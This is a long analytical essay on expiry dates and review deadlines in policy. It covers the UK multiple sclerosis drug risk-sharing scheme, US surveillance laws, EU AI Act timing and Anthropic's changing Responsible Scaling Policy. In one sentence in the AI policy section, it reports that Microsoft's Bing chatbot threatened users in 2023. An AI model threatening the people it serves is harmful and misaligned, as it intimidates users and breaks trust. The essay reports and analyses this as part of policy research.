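Recruitment was due to finish in November 2003 but continued until April 2005. The University of Sheffield team that ran the first phase did not bid for the next contract because it was unhappy with the proposed rules on data access and publication. Parexel, a contract research company, took over. The first results appeared in December 2009, more than seven years after the scheme began. PharmaTimes' *Govt/industry risk-sharing scheme "is failing MS patients"* (2009) reported that the MS Society, a patients' charity, condemned the wait.

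Boggild, Palace and colleagues (2009), in *Multiple sclerosis risk sharing scheme*, found a shortfall of 113% after two years of treatment. A shortfall of 100% would have meant that the drugs did nothing to slow disability, so treated patients had done slightly worse than forecast for untreated patients. But the paper concluded that it was too early to judge whether the drugs were worth their cost, and the scheme's scientific advisory group thought it premature to change prices.

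The advisers' main concern was the comparison with Ontario. The Ontario researchers had smoothed their disability scores, removing temporary improvements. To match them, the British analysts adjusted patients' starting scores so that no later improvement counted. If a patient scored 4 at the start, 3 a year later and 4 again the year after, the adjustment lowered the starting score to 3, so the patient appeared to have got worse despite ending where they began. Such swings were common. Pickin and colleagues had found that 913 patients improved on average while in the study, compared with 1,195 who deteriorated.

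When the analysts used the original starting scores instead, the shortfall of 113% became a surplus of 72%. Another method, which estimated missing second-year scores from first-year progress, increased the shortfall to 156%. Straight Statistics' *Desperate Hubris* pointed out that only 1,479 of the 3,686 patients in the analysis, or 40%, had a valid second-year score. The advisers were right that these results were a poor basis for setting a price.

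### "A costly failure"

James Raftery, a health economist at the University of Southampton, was among the scheme's critics in the *British Medical Journal* in June 2010. Straight Statistics' *NHS nil, Drug Industry 5* reports his estimate that the scheme cost at least £50 million a year, which he thought might make it the most expensive publicly funded health study anywhere. Healthcare in Europe's *Multiple Sclerosis drugs scheme ‘a costly failure’* reports the critics' claim that a prompt two-year assessment could have saved the NHS about £250 million. That is the scheme's entire cost for five years, so the figure assumes that the NHS would have stopped paying altogether. It also assumes that the first analysis was correct.

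Raftery's complaint that the scheme had missed its review dates was better founded. He also argued, according to Straight Statistics' *NICE and public health science challenged by MS risk sharing scheme*, that NICE was now comparing newer multiple sclerosis drugs with those in the scheme. If the NHS was overpaying for the old drugs, the new ones would look better value than they were.

Neil Scolding, a neurologist in Bristol, defended the decision to wait by saying that the study had no randomly chosen comparison group and used a poor measure of disability. But the health departments and companies knew of these flaws when they signed the agreement, and they signed it before they had finished checking the Ontario data. Pickin and colleagues explain that many patients and doctors would have refused a trial in which some people got no treatment, and that the companies would not accept random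 allocation between their products.

The Department of Health's *Equality Impact Screening Assessment* credits the scheme with giving about 12,000 people access to the drugs and helping to increase the number of specialist nurses to more than 200. Scrip's *Problems with risk-sharing study must not deter future collaborations* (2010) argued that the scheme's troubles should not put others off risk-sharing.

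### Better results with a new comparison group

After the first review, the scheme replaced the Ontario data with records of untreated patients in British Columbia from 1980 to 1995 and added a second statistical model. Duddy and Palace, the two neurologists who led the later work, report in *The UK Risk-Sharing Scheme for interferon-beta and glatiramer acetate in multiple sclerosis* that the drugs needed to reduce the loss of quality of life by 38% over six years to be worth their cost. Both models estimated a reduction of 42%.

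The ten-year results were also favourable, but less so. In *Assessing the long-term effectiveness of interferon-beta and glatiramer acetate in multiple sclerosis*, Palace, Duddy and colleagues (2018) estimated that treatment delayed the need for a walking stick by about four years. The scheme's price reviews were designed for patients who started with the relapsing form of the disease. In that group, the drugs reduced the loss of quality of life by 24% on one model and 31% on the other.

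Palace and colleagues also used the British Columbia data to recalculate the results for earlier years. The table shows one model's estimates for the patients with relapsing disease.

| Years of treatment | Reduction in lost quality of life |
|---|---|
| 2 | 72% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 6 | 38% |
| 8 | 26% |
| 10 | 24% |

In 2009 the two-year result had been worse than no treatment, but now it was the best in the study. More complete records may explain part of the change, but the new comparison group and model must have had a large effect. The six-year figure is lower than the 42% reported earlier, partly because the later analysis also counted patients who had switched to other drugs.

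The new comparison group is better than the old one. A model built on it accurately predicted ten years of disability in untreated Welsh patients. But the comparison is still between people treated after 2002 and people whom doctors saw decades earlier in another country. If the disease had become milder in the meantime, as some research suggested, the drugs would seem more effective than they were. Palace and colleagues found no sign of this in recent patients from British Columbia or Wales. However, their two models gave different estimates of how much the drugs had slowed disability itself across all patients, 28% in one and 7% in the other.

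Given these results, a large price cut in 2009 would probably have been a mistake, though the scheme could have corrected it at the next review. The missed reviews should still have taken place. The Department of Health had promised another analysis for spring 2010, but its letter of December 2011, *Multiple Sclerosis Risk Sharing Scheme*, shows that nobody had yet analysed the four-year data. In the same letter, the department reminded NHS bodies that they still had to fund the drugs.

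The ten-year figures might even have justified a price cut. Reductions of 24% and 31% fall short of the six-year target of 38% by 37% and 18%, both beyond the 10% tolerance. The comparison is rough because the scheme adjusted its target for the number of patients who stopped treatment. In June 2018 NICE, which had waited for the scheme's data, recommended three of the four drugs, but only at a discount. It rejected the fourth, Betaferon, but accepted another company's version of the same substance.

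### How often to look

Chance results could also trigger a price cut at any of the scheme's five planned reviews. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied what happens when researchers repeatedly test accumulating data. If a treatment makes no difference, a single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With five equally spaced tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. It would be 23% if each test used only new data, but later tests include the earlier results. If researchers tested four drugs in this way and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 46%.

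Pre-registered criteria therefore have to include the number of looks as well as the threshold. Clinical trials do this with stopping boundaries, which require stronger evidence at each look than a single look would, so that the overall chance of a false alarm stays at 5%. The table shows two common versions for five looks. Stuart Pocock proposed a constant threshold in 1977, and Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one in 1979 that is very strict at first. A result crosses the boundary if its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, is below the figure shown.

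| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

In a large trial, a monitoring board of independent doctors and statisticians sees these interim results in confidence. If the results cross a boundary, the board does not have to recommend stopping the trial. It also considers side effects, missing data and evidence from other trials before advising the trial's sponsor. In the CHARM trials of candesartan, a drug for heart failure, an early fall in deaths crossed the boundary, but the board let the trials continue. By the end, 23% of patients on the drug had died, compared with 25% on placebo, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

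The multiple sclerosis scheme allowed modestly for chance variation in early results by tolerating a larger shortfall at the first review. A stricter boundary would have helped with chance errors, and following more patients in Britain would have made the estimate more precise, but neither would have corrected for a misleading comparison group.

### Who judged the results

Trial boards can use discretion safely partly because their members have no stake in the result. Straight Statistics complained that most of the people running the multiple sclerosis scheme had a stake, and that the local NHS bodies paying for the drugs had no seat on the advisory group. This was somewhat unfair to the advisory group, whose members Palace and colleagues list as four academics, with company representatives attending only as observers.

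The people around the group were less independent. Two of the 2009 paper's authors led the scheme's clinical work and had accepted conference funding from the companies, and a third was a health department official who had helped negotiate the scheme. The MS Trust, a charity that had campaigned for the drugs and appealed against NICE's decision, held the contract with Parexel. Christopher McCabe, a health economist at Leeds, and his colleagues blamed the slow publication on the charity's role. That is hard to prove, but neither the companies nor the charity had much reason to hurry a price cut.

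The published averages could also conceal one drug's poor results if another did well. The scheme set a separate target for each product, but its terms presumed that nobody would publish a product's results without the company's consent. *Glatiramer acetate as a clinically and cost-effective treatment of relapsing multiple sclerosis*, by Giovannoni, Brex and colleagues, later reported that drug's results separately.

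The parties chose a new comparison group after seeing that the old one made the drugs look useless. They had good scientific reasons, but they might not have examined the Ontario data so closely if the first results had been favourable. They could have protected themselves by testing both sets of Canadian data on untreated British patients before the first review, and by agreeing how to handle missing scores. They could also have paid the disputed part of the price into a joint account until the next review, which would have given the companies a reason to want that review on time.

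## American surveillance powers: laws that expire unless renewed

When a review ran late in Britain's multiple sclerosis scheme, the NHS kept paying the old price. A sunset clause, or expiry date, reverses that default, so a power lapses unless its supporters act to keep it.

An expiry date makes a large difference in Washington, where the House, the Senate and the president normally all have to agree to change a law. Suppose each has a 70% chance of supporting a surveillance power, and they decide independently. A permanent power would end only if all three opposed it, so it would survive 97% of the time. A power due to expire would continue only if all three supported it, which would happen 34% of the time. In reality they bargain and usually reach a deal, but the expiry date gives opponents leverage.

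### Where sunset clauses came from

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, after a campaign by the citizens' group Common Cause. Under the law, state agencies would close on set dates unless legislators reviewed them and voted to keep them. By 1981, 36 states had similar laws. Richard Kearney surveyed the states in 1990 and found that a dozen had repealed or suspended theirs. The reviews took a lot of staff time, and legislators closed mostly small agencies. Texas kept its law and, by its own count, has abolished about 40 agencies since 1977 and merged about 50 others. After most reviews, Texas keeps the agency, usually with some changes.

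The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that expiry dates suit new and poorly understood risks, because legislators can act early and reconsider once they know more. Sofia Ranchordás, in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), distinguished sunset clauses from experimental laws, which apply to a limited group or area for a limited time so that officials can compare the results with what happens elsewhere. American surveillance powers have applied to the whole country, and agencies keep most of the results secret. Their sunset clauses don't specify what to measure, so Congress has had to get its evidence from other sources.

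### Section 215 and the telephone records

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001, let the FBI demand business records for terrorism investigations. In 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, accepted the government's argument that this power covered the telephone records of most Americans. The National Security Agency (NSA) collected the numbers, times and lengths of calls, though not what people said. Its analysts could start with a suspect's number and trace contacts up to three steps away. If every phone had 100 contacts, a single search could reach about a million phones.

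| Vote | New expiry date | What Congress could know about the results | What seems to have decided the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | End of 2009 | Nothing, as the court approved the telephone programme two months later | The deadline, after senators won some safeguards |
| May 2011 | June 2015 | A classified paper, which the House Intelligence Committee did not pass on to other members | The deadline |
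| June 2015 | December 2019 | Public findings that the programme had little value | Disclosure, a court ruling and the deadline |
| 2020 | None, as the power lapsed | A finding that the successor programme had produced very little | A dispute about a different surveillance power |

For years no independent body checked whether the programme worked. Congress had created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to examine this kind of question, but all the board's seats were empty from January 2008 to August 2012, according to its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). Congress extended Section 215 four times in that period. The secret court also had to renew its order about every 90 days for the programme to continue. It heard only the government's side and renewed the order roughly thirty times before the board reported.

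In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme to the press. That December, a presidential review group concluded that it "was not essential to preventing attacks", as quoted by the Cato Institute. In January 2014 the oversight board, which had access to classified files, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation, according to Techdirt's *Federal Civil Liberties Board To Issue Scathing Condemnation Of Bulk Metadata Program* (2014). A majority of the board recommended ending the programme.

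Two of the five members dissented. One of them, Rachel Brand, argued that a programme might still matter in a future plot even if it had never stopped one. There is some statistical support for her argument, because having no successes in nearly eight years does not rule out, at the usual 95% level, a true rate of one success every two and a half years. But the board had also examined individual investigations in which the NSA used the records, which is better evidence than the count of successes alone.

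This evidence did not change the law while Congress had no deadline. In November 2014 a bill to end bulk collection fell two votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. The section was also due to expire on 1 June, so senators who liked the programme could no longer keep it by doing nothing. Mitch McConnell, the Senate's Republican leader, wanted to extend the section unchanged but did not have enough votes. The power lapsed for a day, and on 2 June the Senate passed the USA Freedom Act by 67 to 32. Republicans had taken control of the Senate since the failed vote, which should have made reform harder, so the court ruling and the deadline probably account for most of the change.

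Under the new law, phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those within two steps of a court-approved target. In 2017 the agency still received 534 million records from orders covering 40 targets. In 2018 it deleted everything it had collected under the law because companies had sent records it had no right to receive. It then stopped using the programme, but in 2019 the government asked Congress to make the power permanent.

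The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published its findings on this successor programme in February 2020. The programme had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two gave the FBI information it did not already have, and one of those led to a new investigation.

In March 2020 the House passed a bill that would have abolished the telephone programme and renewed the FBI's ordinary power to demand business records. The Senate passed an amended version in May by 80 to 16. President Trump then threatened a veto, angry at the FBI's errors in wiretapping Carter Page, a former adviser to his campaign, under another part of the surveillance law. The House never held its final vote. The telephone programme ended, as the evidence suggested it should, but so did the ordinary records power and a power to follow suspects who switch phones, although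 nobody had shown that those two powers were useless. The FBI could keep using them only in investigations that were already open or concerned earlier events.

### Section 702 and the vote of 2024

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, enacted in 2008, let the government collect foreigners' messages from American companies. The secret court approved the procedures once a year but did not approve each target. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025. The government also collected messages that Americans sent to these targets, and the FBI could search for those messages without a warrant.

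Congress has set a new expiry date at every renewal and has mostly amended the law on those occasions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Before the 2024 renewal, officials disclosed that the FBI had improperly searched for protesters and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. A proposal to require a warrant failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. To win over Republican doubters, House leaders shortened the renewal from five years to two.

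The 2024 law required an FBI supervisor or lawyer to approve most searches for information about Americans, and banned the collection of messages that merely mentioned a target. It also let agencies gather intelligence on drug trafficking and compel help from many more companies. Supporters of tighter limits and supporters of broader powers both added provisions to the bill because the deadline made it likely to pass.

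Supporters of Section 702 can point to a large fall in FBI searches for Americans. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the FBI's figures as 119,383 in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. An older counting method put the figure as high as 3.4 million in 2021, so most of the fall came before the 2024 law. The FBI had changed its search system and training as a deadline at the end of 2023 approached. This is some evidence that an agency behaves better when it will soon need votes to renew its powers, though the secret court had also been criticising the FBI.

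The figures may leave out many searches. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, made this point in testimony to Congress in January 2026, where she also objected to the wider reach of the 2024 law (Goitein 2026). In March the secret court found that analysts had been using filters to pull up Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law required. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that eight days after the ruling, a government fact sheet put the FBI's compliance at 98.9%. The FBI can't count violations in searches it doesn't log.

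The court still approved another year of collection but ordered the government to rebuild the filters. Its yearly review had found a problem that the official statistics did not show, but most members of Congress and the public could not read the ruling. The law required the government to release the ruling or a summary by 13 September, but it had released neither by late October.

### The lapse of June 2026

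The two-year renewal was due to run out on 20 April 2026. Congress then voted on a series of proposals.

| Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Five years, with some changes | House rejected it |
| 17 April | 18 months, unchanged | House blocked it |
| 17 April | Extension to 30 April | Passed |
| 29 April | Three years, with new checks but no warrant | House passed it 235–191; Senate voted 47–52 on 5 June against taking it up |
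| 30 April | A further 45 days | Passed, with a House vote of 261–111 |
| 11 June | Another short extension | House rejected it 198–218 |

The April defeats were partly due to objections to the law itself. Twenty Republicans helped to block the 18-month version, and *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law* (Kim, 2026) describes their long-standing concerns about privacy. House leaders won some of them over with a three-year bill that required FBI lawyers to approve searches for Americans and set prison terms for deliberate misuse. But to get enough votes they also added an unrelated ban on a digital dollar, which made the bill unacceptable to the Senate, according to *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (KIOS, 2026).

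By June the dispute had even less to do with the programme's results. Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting head of national intelligence, and Democrats refused to extend Section 702 while Pulte held the post. It lapsed on 12 June. Three days later, Viviani (2026) reported in *Trump won’t back FISA renewal unless Save America Act passed too* that the president would now support renewal only if Congress also passed an elections bill.

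Collection continued after Section 702 lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the court's existing orders remain valid until they expire, which by most accounts will be on 17 March 2027. The government can therefore keep collecting for nine months after the lapse, much as a European drug company keeps its authorisation by applying for renewal on time. Once the orders expire, officials would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which they could hardly do for 350,000 people.

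In November Jay Clayton, who now heads national intelligence, told Congress that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection. This is weak evidence of whether the country needs Section 702, since the old orders were still in force. Clayton argued for a quick renewal because communications companies might refuse to cooperate, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. That worry has limited legal support, because companies must still obey the existing orders and are still protected from lawsuits. In 2008 the secret court also enforced similar orders after an earlier surveillance law had expired.

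Officials also say that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence brief relies on Section 702. That is good evidence that analysts use the material, but it does not show how much they would have learned without it, or whether they would lose much if searches about Americans required a warrant.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which gave supporters of Section 702 another reason to renew it quickly. Jim Himes, a supporter and the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, urged Republicans to renew it before January. Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026) quotes him as expecting "a very different 702" from the next Congress. Some senators wanted to attach renewal to the annual defence bill, but more than 25 civil liberties groups objected that this would prevent a separate vote on warrants. In early December,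 Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported fears that the defence bill itself might fail for the first time in decades.

### Whether expiry dates bring better decisions

Congress extended Section 215 nine times and Section 702 seven times before each lapsed. About half of these extensions lasted less than six months and only gave members more time to argue, so the totals make renewal look more routine than it was. Renewal was most routine from 2009 to 2011, when Congress kept extending Section 215 and hardly anyone outside the government knew about the telephone programme. After the public found out, an approaching deadline helped turn two critical reports into a law.

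Deadlines also help people pursue unrelated aims. In 2017 the lieutenant governor of Texas, Dan Patrick, held up a bill that would have kept the state's medical board from expiring. This forced the governor to call a special session, where Patrick hoped to pass a law on which toilets transgender people could use. Rebecca Kysar, a tax scholar, argued in 2006 that expiring tax breaks let legislators collect campaign donations at every renewal. Security agencies may gain most from a deadline just after an attack, when few members of Congress want to be blamed for the next one. In 2026, though, the Section 702 deadline gave bargaining power to the president, privacy advocates, opponents of a digital dollar and critics of Pulte, and most of their demands had nothing to do with how well Section 702 worked.

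A legislature could tie a sunset more closely to evidence by requiring an independent evaluation, published several months before the vote. It could also give each power its own expiry date, so that useful programmes do not expire along with a useless one. Both changes would be worth considering for the three-year limit in a proposed federal override of state AI laws. But an evaluation requires a body able to carry it out. In January 2025 Trump removed the oversight board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum more than a year before Section 702 came up for renewal.

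### The European Union's choice between a date and a condition

European lawmakers recently had to choose whether rules in the EU's AI Act of 2024 should start on a fixed date or once a condition was met. The rules place duties on "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Companies were expecting technical standards that would tell them how to comply, but the standards bodies were running late.

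In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the duties start six months after it confirmed that standards or other compliance guidance were available. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the wait would be twelve months. If the Commission never confirmed this, the duties would still start on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in those products.

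The Commission's reason was that companies would otherwise spend money on compliance without knowing what would count as enough. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, preferred certainty. A company can't easily plan its hiring and testing around an announcement that might come in any month. The condition would also have left the timing to the Commission's judgement of when the standards were adequate. Companies help write those standards, so some would have gained from working slowly. In 2026 the lawmakers dropped the condition and kept the two final dates.

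Those were the latest dates the duties could have started under the Commission's plan. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the standards were ready, the rules on hiring software would have applied from 1 September, three months earlier than they now will. Lawmakers gave up that chance of earlier protection in return for a timetable that everyone could know in advance.

A fixed date holds only if lawmakers are willing to keep it, and they had just moved the previous one. If the standards are late again in 2027, companies can make the same argument for another postponement. The AI Act lets the Commission write its own technical specifications when the standards bodies fail to deliver, and doing so well before December 2027 would weaken that argument considerably.

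## AI company safety policies: Anthropic's from 2023 to 2026

European lawmakers disagreed about when AI rules should start, while American politicians have argued about the more basic question of whether to restrict AI before there is strong evidence that it causes serious harm. In 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, he wrote that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". AI companies meanwhile settled on a compromise, promising to add safeguards if their own tests showed that a model had become dangerous.

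### Whether to wait for evidence

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued that governments should adopt "highly committal policy" only against risks that met a high standard of proof. They wanted more research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology. If search engines already give an attacker the same help as a model, restricting the model burdens its users without making anyone much safer. They also asked for a blueprint matching policies to future conditions, so that governments could prepare responses before they needed them.

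Stephen Casper and colleagues replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demands for evidence can be a way to delay. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They also point out that AI companies hold much of the evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong.

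A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth. At the usual 95% confidence level, nine successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 28%.

Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen researchers in Bommasani's group had company ties that their article did not list. This complaint about disclosure is fair, but it does not refute the article's argument. More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish rules that restrict a product from rules that require companies to test it or publish information. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a restriction, but argue that it is a reason to require testing sooner. Bommasani's group reserved its high standard for policies that commit a government heavily, so the two sides could probably agree on many testing rules. They would still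 disagree about a severe danger that tests could neither confirm nor rule out.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, explained them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay release or further development if the safeguards are not ready. In Karnofsky's main example, the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could then release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get this advice, and could keep it only if terrorists were highly unlikely to steal it.

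People who expect such a model within a year and people who never expect one can both accept this promise, much as Australia and Japan could both accept the tuna rule. The sceptics expect the promise to require little more than some tests.

But the tests are hard to design. A conclusive experiment would require novices to build and release a real weapon, so developers use easier substitutes, such as exam questions on biology. A low score is reassuring, because a model that fails the exam would make a poor adviser. But a high score is only weak evidence that the model could guide a novice through laboratory work, which is much harder than answering questions.

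### Anthropic's policy and its amendments

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months.

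| Version | Effective | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Original policy, with the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced tests chosen in advance with a written case that a model is far enough from each threshold |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added thresholds, and dropped a promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current one |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrowed the group of insiders that ASL-3 security must stop |
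| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the unilateral promise to pause, and added regular risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated research, and noted that Anthropic might still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let Anthropic's trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated research again |

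Anthropic also broadened the conditions under which it could relax its promise. In 2023 it expected to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. By October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to act.

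Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. No one else has to agree, so the company can change its policy about as easily as an American agency can rewrite informal guidance. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. The record for version 3.0, the largest revision, is two sentences and a link to a blog post.

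### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 and could not tell whether it had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. That threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic reported a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. The model helped substantially, but having a better written plan is still far from having a working weapon.

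Version 2.0 had required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough from the threshold, which it could no longer do. On 22 May it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. The safeguards included stronger security against theft of the model and classifiers, which are programs that screen questions and answers for help with such weapons.

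The default therefore decided the case when the measurements were inconclusive. In a blog post, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop the classifiers, but also describes the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable, so this was an easy test of the promise. Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet eight days before the release, when version 2.2 stopped requiring security against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that terrorists were more likely to get around a public model's safeguards than to steal the model through an employee. That is plausible, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a change made so close to the deadline was a sensible correction or a convenient one.

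Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial of whether models help with biological work, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this commitment with a list of measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do and a list of stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap with separate goals for improving safety and grades its own progress towards them.

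Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its tests had left it unsure whether models had crossed thresholds, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. The American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And a single company might be unable to build the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The company could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

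Anthropic also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. The argument is serious, but Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, and its October 2024 policy had already allowed for it, provided that Anthropic publicly admitted the danger. The difficulty of building the safeguards therefore explains the change better than rivals' behaviour does. Barro and Gordon's model suggests that a weaker promise can be easier to believe than a strict one, but Anthropic weakened its promise before facing a situation in which keeping the strict version would be expensive.

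Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has described another problem with strict thresholds. If the required safeguards do not exist, employees who find that a model has crossed a threshold in effect halt the company's work. This puts them under pressure to declare the model below the threshold, so the company may learn less about the danger. Removing the automatic halt relieves that pressure but makes the finding less useful to everyone else. A company could instead keep the halt and have someone outside the company make the finding.

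Critics saw the change as a retreat. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, recounts some of their complaints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objected to the loss of the unilateral commitments. He also said that a separate document, which Anthropic wrote to comply with California law, contained no binding limits on how the company uses models internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with examples of costly decisions it had made for safety, including delaying a powerful model called Mythos. Those examples are evidence of good intentions, but they don't replace a commitment, because the company made each decision when the case arose.

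### If a rival releases without safeguards

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also left themselves room to respond to careless rivals. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The announcement would make an adjustment uncomfortable, but OpenAI itself would decide whether the conditions had been met.

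Google DeepMind was vaguer in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do much less good if only some developers adopt them. Its adoption of the framework might depend on what other companies did. It did not specify how many rivals would have to fall short, or promise to announce when it relaxed a safeguard for this reason.

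Anthropic's current policy commits it to delay in two cases. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has made a strong case that the model is safe, and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker than theirs. It will then delay until it catches up. The first commitment is unlikely to apply while the leading American companies are, as Amodei says, often only a few months apart. A single careless competitor is enough to prevent the second from applying.

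### A threshold met in November 2026

The revised policy soon faced a harder case than Opus 4. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, because faster progress could bring every other danger sooner. In February 2026 Anthropic defined this as a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By July it had revised the definition twice. Under the new definition, Anthropic would have to observe or expect progress at double the fastest rate it had seen over an extended period without significant help from AI, and also double the rate it would expect without that help. Automation would also have to be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend would have to seem likely to bring further acceleration. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

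Doubling the rate squares the yearly gain, because gains in AI multiply. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years of progress in one would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under two, but that Anthropic thought it plausible the true figure was higher. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, saw the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In the policy's example, that would mean a 76-fold gain, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two.

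Nobody could measure progress precisely enough to tell these apart. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR later estimated that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In the same example, that range gives a gain of anywhere from 17-fold to 729-fold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

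Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it reported its decision in an amended prospectus on 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are consistent because the later one is based on a forecast.

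Including forecasts is sensible because faster progress shows up in test scores only after the research behind them is finished, and Anthropic admitted that it had missed such an acceleration in the past. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind or how much faster it expected progress to become.

The decision also gives Karnofsky's argument some support. Anthropic declared a threshold met before its current models had clearly crossed it, at a time when the declaration would not force it to stop work. Its legal duty not to mislead investors may also have encouraged candour.

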